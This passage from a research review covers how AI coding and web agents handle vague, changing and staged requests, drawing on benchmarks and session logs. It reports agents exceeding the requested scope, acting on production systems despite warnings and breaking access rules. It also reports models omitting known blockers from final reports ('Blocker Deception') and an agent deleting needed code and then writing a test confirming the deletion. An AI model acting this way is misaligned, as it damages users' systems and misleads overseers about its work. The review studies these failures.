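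The type of system mattered too. Agents exceeded the scope of the request in 14% of runs on issue tracking and similar work, and in 77% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring. A change to a shared alerting rule or storage limit can affect every service that uses it, whereas closing the wrong issue affects only that issue.

### Why warnings of damage had little effect

Half of the instructions placed the task on a contained system, and half on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems. When they acted, their rates of safe success were 42.4% and 43.0%, respectively. Under the ask-or-guess rule, an agent should need more confidence to act when a mistake would do more harm. These agents responded somewhat to uncertainty about the target, but hardly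 at all to how much harm a mistake would do.

Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means. A warning that the system is in production indicates danger but doesn't point to a missing fact, so it gives the agent nothing specific to ask. The agent has also already settled on a plausible target, and the warning gives it no reason to pick another. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it separately.

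The evidence that agents ignore danger is not clear-cut. The warning changed only the wording of the instruction, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same thing with or without it. The vaguer versions of the intended action also contained hints of a production environment, so some of the caution agents showed on those versions may have been a response to danger rather than vagueness. Agents acted less often on them, and Claude Code with Haiku asked questions in 63% of runs at the third level of intent, compared with 30% at the clearest level. Explicit warnings raised this agent's rate of asking from 42% to 47%. Two of the three models are small ones from 2025, and current leading models may respond differently.

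### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent can limit the harm of a wrong assumption by telling the user about it. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour on a page headed "Blocker Deception". A blocker here is something that stops the work, not a gap that an experimenter has planted.

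The system card's summary, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, describes these as known obstacles (Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The omissions therefore differ from many of the false entries in Opus 5.5's handover notes, which the agent may have believed. Suppose the agent building the export looks for the company's list of authorized users and finds the file missing. It writes its own list and reports that the export is finished. The agent knows that it made the list up, but the manager has no reason to check it.

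OpenAI also reports that adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. The models could therefore report obstacles but often did not by default. Developers who use the same models in another harness may need to add similar instructions.

### When a disclosed guess is better than a question

For a low-stakes choice that is easy to reverse, a guess that the agent discloses may serve the user better than a question. GPT-6 Astra works roughly this way, according to OpenAI, its developer. OpenAI says the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can continue with other parts of the job while it waits. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but holds back on consequential decisions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the later GPT-6.2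 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He draws on users' mostly negative reactions, not a controlled test.

The SWE-RPG tasks show why asking about everything would be impractical. If each question took 15 minutes of the user's time, resolving all 4.5 unstated requirements in a task would take more than an hour. The average run took 8.5 minutes and cost $1.59. It would usually be quicker to let the agent finish, read a list of its assumptions and have it redo the work if one is wrong.

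This only works if the agent knows what it has assumed. An agent that changes how OpenRefine imports every type of file may never have thought about comma-separated files, so it can't mention them. It also has to disclose its assumptions reliably. In the export example, a wrong file format costs half an hour if the manager reads about it early and four hours if nobody notices. If the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong and discloses its guess with probability d, the expected loss in hours is

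0.3 × [0.5d + 4(1 − d)]

Asking takes 15 minutes, so guessing is better only when d is above about 0.9. An agent that disclosed half of its guesses would lose about 40 minutes on average. The omissions OpenAI found are therefore direct evidence against relying on disclosed guesses by default, although the effect of the added instructions suggests that developers can reduce them.

The AmbigQA results matter little here because a wrong answer to a trivia question is easy to correct, and because Su and Cardie did not separate answers that stated their assumption, such as "in the 1982 film", from answers that did not. SWE-RPG is stronger evidence that agents' guesses are often wrong, but a user can still reject a code change, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether agents disclosed their assumptions.

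UnderSpecBench provides the strongest evidence against letting agents assume, at least for actions that are hard to undo. If an agent deletes a database because of a wrong assumption, disclosing that assumption in the final report does not restore the data. AM-Bench supports the same conclusion for access rules, since its agents often broke restrictions that nobody had told them about. Neither result is a reason to avoid guessing minor details such as a button's position. But an agent that guesses only when a mistake would do little harm must be able to recognize those cases. The agents in UnderSpecBench responded weakly to warnings, which suggests that they were poor at this.

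Ji and colleagues therefore recommend that a person approve actions on shared live systems, and that the operating system block the most dangerous commands or require confirmation from outside the agent. However, they cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, and people who accept nearly everything may not read closely enough to notice that the agent has picked the wrong database.

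## Experiments in which the request changes mid-task

Users change their minds, so an agent can ask all the right questions at the start and still have to redo work later. Records of real sessions are the best evidence of how often this happens. To test how well agents handle these changes, researchers let an agent start a task, introduce a prepared change, and check whether the finished work fits the new request.

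### What a correct revision requires

Suppose the manager's original ticket is for an export button and a weekly email that sends the same export to the regional managers. The agent writes the code that builds the file for both the button and the email, and adds the permission check. It leaves out the column of customer notes to make the file small enough to attach. It schedules the weekly email and sends the regional managers a test message. Then the manager writes, "Forget the emails, just do the button."

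The agent has to notice that this message withdraws part of the request, then work out which requirements still hold. The permission check and the row limit still apply, although the message mentions neither. If large exports run in the background, the agent may have planned to email users when their files are ready. It is unclear whether the manager meant those emails too, so this is a good time for the agent to ask.

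The agent also has to undo what no longer fits. It should delete the weekly schedule and restore the notes column, which it removed only for the attachment. The column is easy to forget because the manager's message doesn't refer to it. The agent should keep the code that builds the file, even though it wrote that code partly for the emails. It can't unsend the test message, so someone has to tell the regional managers to ignore it.

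Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify actions by how far an agent can take them back. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, and creating one is reversible. After sending an email, an agent can only follow it with a correction, and it can do nothing about a settled payment. Better planning after the request changes can't undo the email or the payment, which is a reason to leave such actions until late in a task.

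They also tested a rule for revising. The agent goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action that it can't simply reverse, compensates for that action's effects, and continues from there. With DeepSeek-V3, a judge model gave the results an average of 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for starting over. The agent discarded an average of 0.8 completed actions per run under the rule, compared with 11.4 when it started over.

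The rule worked least well for cancelled requirements. An agent that knew about the cancellation from the start scored 4.94, presumably because it had less to do. One that learned of it after acting scored 2.94 with the rule and 3.46 when it started again. For the other kinds of change, scores with advance knowledge were at most 0.75 points higher than with the rule. The model is old and the tools were simulated, but the size of the gap suggests that a cancellation is much easier to handle before acting than after.

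Going back to the earliest conflict also discards later work that is still valid. The alternative is to decide separately whether to keep, adjust or discard each earlier result, which is difficult. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user now wants to be near the airport, the agent must redo both filters, because it applied the rating filter to hotels in the old location. But the rating requirement hasn't changed, so a model that evaluates that step alone may keep the old result.

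Chowdhury first had GPT-4o judge each step separately in 188 artificial plans. It saved only 28% of the reusable work and reused 30 out-of-date results. Chowdhury then asked it once what kind of change the user had made, and a program traced the consequences through the plan. This saved all the reusable work without reusing anything out of date, and two other models did equally well. The program had a record of which steps depended on which, but an agent in a real codebase would have to work that out.

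### Interrupted web tasks

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced InterruptBench, which uses 165 web tasks with known answers, on sites that include a shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 split each original request into a starting request and a later message, and the researchers reviewed every split. The later message supplies a missing detail (an addition), corrects a mistake (a revision) or removes an unwanted condition (a retraction). Together, the starting request and the message mean the same as the original request, so the original answer is still correct.

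To time the message, the researchers first let the agent finish the starting request uninterrupted. They then replay the first 60% of its actions (12 out of 20, for example), insert the message and let the agent continue. The website stays as the agent left it.

A change delivered at a fixed percentage of the run can reach different agents at different stages of the same task. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later web benchmark, instead delivers each change when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing its first search results. In the median task, the earliest agent reached that stage 36 percentage points sooner in its run than the latest agent did.

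The table shows the percentage of InterruptBench tasks that each agent completed after the message, and how many more or fewer actions it took on average than when it received no message.

| Model | Success: addition | Success: revision | Success: retraction | Actions: addition | Actions: revision | Actions: retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 54 | 52 | −1.0 | −4.4 | −8.1 |
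| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 41 | 39 | +0.8 | −2.6 | −5.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 38 | 0.0 | −2.2 | −6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 | 26 | 30 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3 | 27 | 26 | 28 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −5.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 | 18 | 19 | −0.5 | +1.2 | −1.7 |

The average success rate was 36% for additions and 34% for both revisions and retractions, so no type is clearly the hardest. But the retraction score overstates how well the agents handled retractions, because in many tasks they could apparently ignore the retraction and still succeed. Zou and colleagues meant every message to be essential, yet agents that never received the retraction still gave the right answer 21% of the time, compared with 11% for agents that missed an addition and 3% for those that missed a revision.

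Among the tasks that agents failed without the message, they succeeded with it on 32% of those involving revisions, 31% of those involving additions and 23% of those involving retractions. This suggests that retractions are the hardest, although the retraction tasks may also have been harder to begin with.

Every model finished in fewer actions after a retraction, but these savings are also hard to interpret because the comparison run still had to meet the condition that the user had retracted. Additions barely changed the number of actions but increased the models' output, by 44% for Haiku and 8% for Opus. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message, so allowing more time would probably not have helped much.

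In one failed run, the agent noticed a change to the request but did not carry it out. The user had asked it to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the journey should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent changed the starting point in the form and recalculated both routes.

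InterruptBench has no condition in which the agent gets the full request at the start, so nobody can tell how many of Opus's failures were due to the interruption and how many would have happened anyway.

### Changes to a coding project

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) lets a coding agent begin a task, saves its conversation and files, and resumes the agent twice from the saved point, once with the original request and once with a change to it. If the agent succeeds without the change and fails with it, an inability to do the original task is an unlikely explanation, though chance can still make the two continuations differ.

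The benchmark has 120 scenarios based on real projects, ten for each of 12 kinds of change, and tests each scenario at nine points. Seven kinds affect the workspace, such as a colleague's edits, a changed interface or a replaced server process. Three affect the goal: a newly disclosed constraint, a correction or a revised aim. In the remaining two, the agent relies on evidence that is out of date or belongs to something else.

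To pass, an agent must complete the changed task, preserve everything that is still valid, including other people's work, and cause no forbidden side effects. It must also inspect the current state before its first edit after the change, and again after its last edit. An agent that fails any check fails the run. Before accepting a scenario, the researchers confirmed that a solution ignoring the change would fail and that two different correct solutions would pass.

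These checks catch errors that ordinary tests miss. In a task from Django, a colleague added a function that controls when the software may combine certain database operations. GPT-5.6 Sol used the function at first, then deleted it while fixing the original issue. All 39 of the original tests passed, but the run failed because the colleague's function was gone.

All 17 systems did worse after a change. The table shows results for the six that did best without a change. The last column shows the percentage of tasks each system completed without the change that it also completed with the change.

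| Model | Success without change (%) | Success with change (%) | Successes kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 18 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54 | 16 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 13 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 31 | 12 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 10 | 29 |

Results for workspace changes varied widely with the type of change. When a user edited the code the agent was working on, Kimi K3 succeeded both with and without the change in 64% of cases, and Fable 5.1 in 61%. These figures also count tasks that the agent finished before the change arrived. When a tool or login session changed, every system scored zero.

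Goal changes were consistently difficult. Thirteen systems scored zero when a new constraint came to light, while Fable 5.1 reached 16% and Astra 15%. In 24 runs with detailed records, GPT-5.6 Sol failed all six goal changes, including three in which it had succeeded without the change. It passed four of the 14 workspace changes, compared with seven of the same 14 without the change.

Several of those failures involve a requirement beyond the latest message. In Fluentd, a log collector, a reviewer asked the agent to report some expected errors more quietly while still treating undelivered messages as failures. The agent made the errors quieter but stopped treating some undelivered messages as failures. In another run, a cancellation arrived after an external action had already gone through. The agent compensated for it and stopped, but left cancelled code or some other unauthorized edit in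 the project.

Other failures are due more to the strictness of the checks. In a task from scikit-learn, the agent correctly moved an item in a list after a reviewer's correction, but failed because it had also added a test, which many developers would have welcomed, outside the permitted files. All 17 systems also scored zero on out-of-date evidence, where an agent that writes correct code still fails if it doesn't fetch the evidence again. Part of the overall drop therefore comes from extra checks that apply only after a change.

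### Voice agents with tools running

*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave five commercial voice agents five requests at once, then interrupted them while the tools were running to reprioritize, withdraw or add a task. Without an interruption, the agents reported every required result in 80% of conversations. The rate fell to 68% after a change of priority, 74% after a withdrawal and 59% after an addition.

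Adding a task raises the number of results to report from five to six, which makes the job harder in itself, while withdrawing one lowers it to four. If the agents were equally likely to deliver each result, independently of the others, the 80% baseline would imply about 77% for six results and 84% for four. Both actual rates are well below that, so the number of results explains little of the loss after an addition and none of it after a withdrawal.

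The agents seldom missed an added task, and three of the five agents reported its result every time. They more often missed one of the five original tasks. GPT Live 1.0 had a different weakness, in that it reported results for withdrawn tasks in 12 of 20 conversations.

### Why revisions fail

SWE-Shift has the best comparison for ruling out ordinary difficulty with the original task. However, the changed task may itself be harder, and SWE-Shift can't test this because no agent received the changed version from the start. Two other studies include that comparison, but in both the agents have little work to undo.

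DynaRev gave agents 30 web tasks, either with all the requirements stated at the start or with some added during the task. Across five models, adding requirements late improved the result in 32% of cases and worsened it in 28%, so late additions are evidently not harmful in themselves.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle requirements that users replace or withdraw. Its test, IntentFlux, gives a model the same final task either directly or through a conversation in which the user changes details. Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when they received them directly, but only 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes. Conversations of equal length without changes lowered scores only slightly, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

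Agents fail partly because they don't notice that the request has changed. In DynaRev, agents responded appropriately right after a change only 67% to 69% of the time. But for most models, an appropriate first response made the agent only slightly more likely to meet the new requirement in the end. In IntentFlux, giving one model an exact list of the final requirements just before it answered recovered 44% of the lost performance. The rest remained lost even though the model no longer had to work out what the user wanted.

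The old conversation may contribute to agents' failures after a request changes. Huang and colleagues told five SWE-Shift systems about the change, showed them the current state and removed the earlier dialogue. Together these steps raised the paired success rate by 6 to 9 percentage points, but no system exceeded 18%. Removing the dialogue contributed most for four of the five. In DynaRev, a single rewritten request that combined all the changes raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average score from 0.65 to 0.72. Restarting the browser lowered it to 0.59, because the agent lost useful progress.

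Agents struggle to undo old work even when they don't have to notice a change in the request. *RepoClean* (2026) tests coding agents that are explicitly told to remove obsolete code. Some kept code they should have removed, and all seven models broke tests that had previously passed. One agent deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote its own test to confirm that it was gone. Agents also damage earlier work when users only add to a request over several rounds. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 11.4% of the requirements that had passed a check failed a later one.

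Stronger models complete more tasks when the request changes, but the evidence that they are better at revising is weak. Opus 4.5 scored highest on InterruptBench for every type of change, but this could reflect greater skill at using websites. In SWE-Shift, when the request stayed the same, Astra succeeded more than twice as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the two models kept almost the same share of their successes when the request changed. That comparison may understate Astra's skill at revising, since its successes probably include harder tasks. The evidence from DynaRev is no clearer. Claude Opus 5.5 met 68% of the requirements in an average task, while the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash met 74%.

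## Experiments in which requirements arrive in stages

When requirements arrive in stages, the agent finishes each job before the user sends the next request. It then has to work with the structure of its earlier work, which it chose without knowing what would come next. An interrupted agent, by contrast, has to change its plan in the middle of a job and may have to abandon half-finished work.

Suppose the manager asks for CSV export on Monday, and the agent writes one long function that checks permissions, selects the rows and writes the file. On Wednesday the manager asks for Excel files as well, and on Friday for a weekly email. The agent can keep adding branches to the function, copy it for each new feature, or split it into parts that all the features share. Any of these approaches could pass Friday's tests. But if the manager later changes who may export, an agent that made copies has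 to find and update every copy.

An agent that does badly when requirements arrive in stages may have lost track of which ones still apply, written code that is hard to extend, or become less reliable as its session grew longer. The remedy depends on the cause. An up-to-date list of requirements would help an agent that loses track of them, but not one whose code is hard to extend.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user edit the code while the agent was working on it. The edits lowered the success rate by 7.7 percentage points on average, but they are closer to an interruption than to a staged request.

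### The same requirements, at once or in stages

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* tests staged requirements most directly. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks based on 34 existing software projects. One task, for the drawing program Excalidraw, has six stages. The user first asks for a menu for growing a diagram from a selected shape, then for new shapes joined to the old one by arrows, then for arrows that reroute when someone drags a shape. Later requests add to earlier ones and never withdraw them.

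Twelve models attempted every task in three setups, all in Claude Code. In the first, the agent received all the requirements in a single message. In the second, it received them in successive requests and kept its files and conversation between stages. The third setup added bug reports to the second. These reports described requirements the agent had failed to meet, and it had up to two chances per stage to fix them. An attempt succeeded if the final code met every requirement and still passed the project's original tests. The table gives success rates in percent and average token use in millions.

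| Model | All at once | In stages | In stages, with bug reports | Tokens, all at once | Tokens, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5 | 62.3 | 70.5 | 5.2 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 54.1 | 70.5 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Hy4-Preview | 47.5 | 52.5 | 68.9 | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7 | 57.4 | 70.5 | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6 | 57.4 | 70.5 | 8.8 | 13.1 |
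| GLM 5.3 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 11.3 | 20.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 39.3 | 47.5 | 57.4 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 36.1 | 49.2 | 62.3 | 6.6 | 12.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.1 | 49.2 | 60.7 | 10.1 | 13.8 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| All models | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 | 6.9 | 12.1 |

Every model did better when the requirements came in stages, and better still with bug reports. All three scenarios used the same starting code, final requirements and final tests, so the differences come from how the user delivered the work rather than from how much the task demanded.

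Staging changes more than the timing of requirements. An agent with staged requests gets a new turn to concentrate on each one, whereas an agent with the full list gets one session and may stop too early. Agents also used about 75% more tokens when they worked in stages, but the extra computation doesn't explain the gains in any simple way. GPT-6 Astra used more than five times as many tokens in stages and Grok 4.6 only about a fifth more, yet both gained 9.8 points. A fairer comparison would give an agent all the requirements at the start and then several more turns to finish the work.

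The result is good evidence that staging by itself does not hurt agents' performance, at least on tasks like these. Staged work may be harder in other settings, since more than half of these tasks have only two stages, and the agent extends a project that other developers designed, so its own early choices constrain it less than they would in a program it had written from scratch.

Bug reports raised the average success rate by 12.4 percentage points, but agents that received one after failing a stage's checks met all the requirements so far within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. In 119 cases, a model failed a task without bug reports and succeeded in the scenario that allowed them. In 57 of these, the successful run never received a report, so the improvement was due to chance variation between runs. Chance can also make results worse, and 28 tasks that succeeded without bug reports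 failed when they were allowed. The net gain is therefore a better measure of the reports' value than the number of failures that became successes.

### Why staged tasks still failed

The researchers examined all 263 runs that ended in failure despite bug reports. Damage to earlier work was the main cause of only 5% of these failures. In about three-quarters, the main cause was incorrect behaviour, code that did not build or run, or a feature that the agent wrote but never connected to the part of the program people use. These are mostly ordinary programming faults that could also occur in a single-stage task.

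Agents often failed to catch them because they tested poorly. In 75% of the failed runs, the agent either did not test the feature as a user would encounter it or tested a substitute. For example, one agent successfully tested an internal function while the live service kept running the old code. The equivalent in the export example would be testing the Excel writer on its own without ever clicking the button.

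Models differed widely in how well they preserved requirements they had already met. GPT-6 Astra still met all 57 of the requirements that the researchers could track into later stages, while Grok 4.6 stopped meeting 13 of 46. In one task based on the chat program NextChat, Grok repaired the first stage after a bug report, then introduced an error that stopped the program from working. It added features through four more stages without fixing the error and met one of six requirements at the end.

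Models with higher overall success are not always better at this skill. GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight of 55 requirements, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost only one of 62, although it completed fewer tasks in both of the scenarios that had no bug reports. The counts are small, and each model's count covers only requirements it had already met.

FeatureLoop also gives some evidence about whether agents anticipate what a user will want. Of the 147 requirements that came after the first request, the researchers judged 16 to be safe to implement early and largely predictable from what the user had already said. When these were checked before the user asked for them, agents had already met them in 25% of cases. As one would expect, agents almost never met a requirement early when it depended on new information.

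### When only the history differs

An agent that receives several requests must work out which requirements still apply before it changes any code. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately, using several histories of requests that all end in the same specification. The agent saw one complete history and started from a fresh copy of the project, so none of its own earlier code could interfere.

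In one task, a program must raise an error if a required secret, such as a password, is missing. If an optional secret is missing, the program must return a default value or nothing. The direct version states both rules once. Another version first asks for the old behaviour, then replaces it with the two rules. The other versions repeat the rules, split them across messages, or add a temporary requirement and then cancel it.

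Wu and colleagues ran seven models in two harnesses on five tasks, with three attempts at each version. They then grouped runs with the same task, model, harness and attempt number but different histories. The direct run succeeded in 100 of the groups with complete results. The last column shows how many of those 100 failed when the history changed.

| History | Average success (%) | Failures among 100 direct successes |
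|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 78.8 | – |
| Repeated | 75.8 | 19 |
| Split across messages | 77.7 | 11 |
| Old rule replaced | 81.1 | 8 |
| Temporary rule cancelled | 80.3 | 13 |

The four indirect histories average 78.7%, almost exactly the same as the direct one. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the 35 groups that succeeded with the direct version but failed with at least one of the others. They conclude that the path to a specification can change which runs succeed, even if it doesn't change the average.

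Chance could produce the same pattern. The 100 groups contain 400 runs with an indirect history, and 51 of those failed, or about 13%. If every run had an independent 13% chance of failure whatever its history, the share of groups with at least one failure would be

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%

The observed 35% is below that. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs vary and that their control runs don't provide a baseline for the figure. The largest number of failures came after simple repetition, in which the user changed nothing, so the figure is weak evidence of trouble with revised requirements.

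The averages are more informative and suggest that agents can usually identify the current requirements when they read the whole history before starting. With only five tasks, the study could have missed a modest effect. Its histories are also short, and scores on IntentFlux fell sharply after conversations with many changes.

### Building on its own code or a reference solution

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much an agent's own earlier work holds it back in *EvoCode-Bench*. They gave 13 models 26 programming tasks, each with five to 15 rounds of requests. In the continuous version, the agent keeps its files and session throughout, while in the single-round version it starts each round from a reference solution to all the earlier rounds.

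Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54% in the continuous version and 77% in the single-round version. GPT-5.5 scored 52% and 74%, and Opus 4.6 scored 44% and 79%. Single-round scores were 22 to 40 points higher for all but one model. They also stayed fairly steady from the third round to the eighth, so later requests were apparently not much harder in themselves.

But the continuous version stops as soon as the agent fails a round, and every remaining round scores zero. This would lower the score even if the agent's own code were as good a base as the reference solution. For example, an agent with a 75% chance of passing any round it attempts, regardless of who wrote the earlier code, would pass an average of 34% of eight rounds in a single continuous attempt.

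The researchers gave each agent four continuous attempts and counted a round as passed if any attempt passed it. The agent in this example would score 70% if the attempts were independent, but still 34% if they always succeeded or failed on the same rounds. Real attempts fall in between, so the stopping rule could account for anything from a small part of the gap to nearly all of it.

Shen and colleagues also report that agents could solve 57% of the failed rounds when they started from the reference solution. This figure has a similar weakness, because the failed rounds probably include many that no continuous attempt reached. The comparison still helps identify models that do worse on a long project than their results on single requests suggest. Opus 4.6 had the highest single-round score of the 13 models but came third in the continuous version.

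### How agents' code deteriorates

A program can pass its tests while becoming harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly, using 36 problems with three to eight stages each. The agent writes a program from scratch, then extends its own code at every later stage. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent must choose the internal design.

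In one problem, the agent must build a tool that searches source code. The first stage requires only simple text searches of Python files. Later stages add two more languages, searching by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that designs its first version only for Python will have to rewrite much of it.

The study uses two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

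verbosity = (flagged or duplicated lines) / (all lines)

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every branch. Each function has a "mass" of

complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose the export code has one 100-line function with a complexity of 16 and four 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100, or 160, and the small ones have a mass of 20 each. Erosion is 160/240, or 67%. If the agent split the large function into four small ones like the others, erosion would fall to zero.

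Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven settings instead of moving the shared logic into a separate function.

The researchers compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 changes from each project's history. A step in the table is one stage for an agent and one sampled change for a human project. The growth figures for the human projects are medians.

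| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the human code and twice as eroded. The human code also got worse, but much more slowly. Some recent changes to the human projects probably involved AI, but verbosity and erosion shifted only slightly after January 2024 in the 321 projects with enough data.

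The comparison is rough. The people and the agents wrote different programs, and a stage can add a whole feature, while a sampled change may be a small fix. The patterns of wasteful code also come partly from faults seen in agents' work, which may make agents look worse. These patterns can't explain the growth in verbosity, though, because nearly all of that growth came from duplication. The rise within the agents' runs is stronger evidence than the ratio to human code.

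### Better instructions and the rate of decline

Orlanski and colleagues also tested two prompts meant to improve the code. One listed habits to avoid, such as wordy code and needless complexity, and the other told the agent to plan before coding. With either prompt, the agents wrote cleaner programs from the start. The list of habits to avoid reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21.

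The prompts generally did not slow the later deterioration, and quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over time when prompted with the list of habits. A prompt can apparently change how an agent writes new code more easily than it can get the agent to reorganize old code when a new request makes the earlier design unsuitable.

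Cleaner code did not make the agents more successful. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 14.8% of stages with the basic prompt, the best result in the study, but at 9.2% with the list of habits and 8.2% with planning. Those two prompts also raised costs by an average of 12.1%. The extra instructions may have distracted agents from the task, or the benefits of a better structure may take more than eight stages to appear. The study doesn't show that poor structure caused the failures. Agents passed the core tests less often at later stages, but those stages may have been harder, and SlopCodeBench has no run that starts a later stage from good code.

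### Change, design or a long session

An agent's code can deteriorate without a long conversation, as it does in SlopCodeBench, where the agent starts each stage with only the new specification and its existing files. Those files do grow, so the agent has more to read at each stage. In FeatureLoop, agents kept the whole conversation and still did better when requirements arrived in stages than when they arrived all at once. In SpecPath, adding neutral messages to the direct request lowered success by about four points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. A long history may matter more when it is full of the agent's own work. In SWE-Shift, removing the earlier dialogue helped most of the systems on which it was tried.

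Users in FeatureLoop never withdraw or replace a requirement, so trouble with changed requirements can't explain agents' failures there. It may explain some failures in EvoCode-Bench. In its early rounds, agents passed 43% of the rounds that extended the program, 32% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25% of those that conflicted with an earlier requirement. The difference shrank in later rounds. SpecPath found no such drop in performance when rules were replaced or cancelled before the agent had written any code. Changing finished work may therefore be harder for agents than understanding what the user now wants, although EvoCode-Bench and SpecPath used different tasks and mostly different models.

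Weak design is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. SlopCodeBench shows that agents often leave their code in a worse state, and EvoCode-Bench shows that they score higher when they start from a reference solution. But an agent that starts from a reference solution also avoids any hidden mistakes in its own code and the long session in which it wrote that code. To isolate the effect of design, an experimenter could give agents two versions of the same working program, one tidy and one tangled, and ask for the same new feature in each.

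## Records of real sessions with coding agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what to leave out of a request or when to change it. Session logs record work in which nobody planned these omissions and changes. They contain users' messages, the agent's replies and the tools it used, and sometimes the code that ended up in the project. Researchers can use them to find out how often people add requirements late, what they complain about, and how much finished work the agent then discards.

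A log shows what users wanted only through what they wrote. Suppose the manager asks for an export button, gets one that every user can see, and replies "thanks". The log is the same whether the manager wanted everyone to see the button or hasn't noticed the data leak. A log also doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat*, which describes one dataset of sessions, notes that exactly one system answered each prompt. The data therefore can't show whether another agent would have done better, or whether asking a question would have saved the work.

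Real requests tend to grow after the first message. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turned recorded sessions into coding tasks and traced each requirement to the messages that supported it. In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one supporting message came after the opening one, and about 14% of the tasks spanned more than one session. A benchmark that gave an agent only the opening message would usually omit part of what the developer eventually asked for.

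### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of agents' questions. It examined about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. To protect users' privacy, Claude read the sessions and classified them, including by how complex each task was. The unit of analysis is the turn, which runs from a user's message until the agent stops or the user interrupts it.

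Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the summary of findings reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026) reports that Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Anthropic's text doesn't state these percentages, which probably come from its chart, but their ratio of 2.3 fits its comparison of questions with interruptions.

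Claude also grouped the reasons for a sample of stops and interruptions. The most common ones were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | % | Why people interrupted | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32 |
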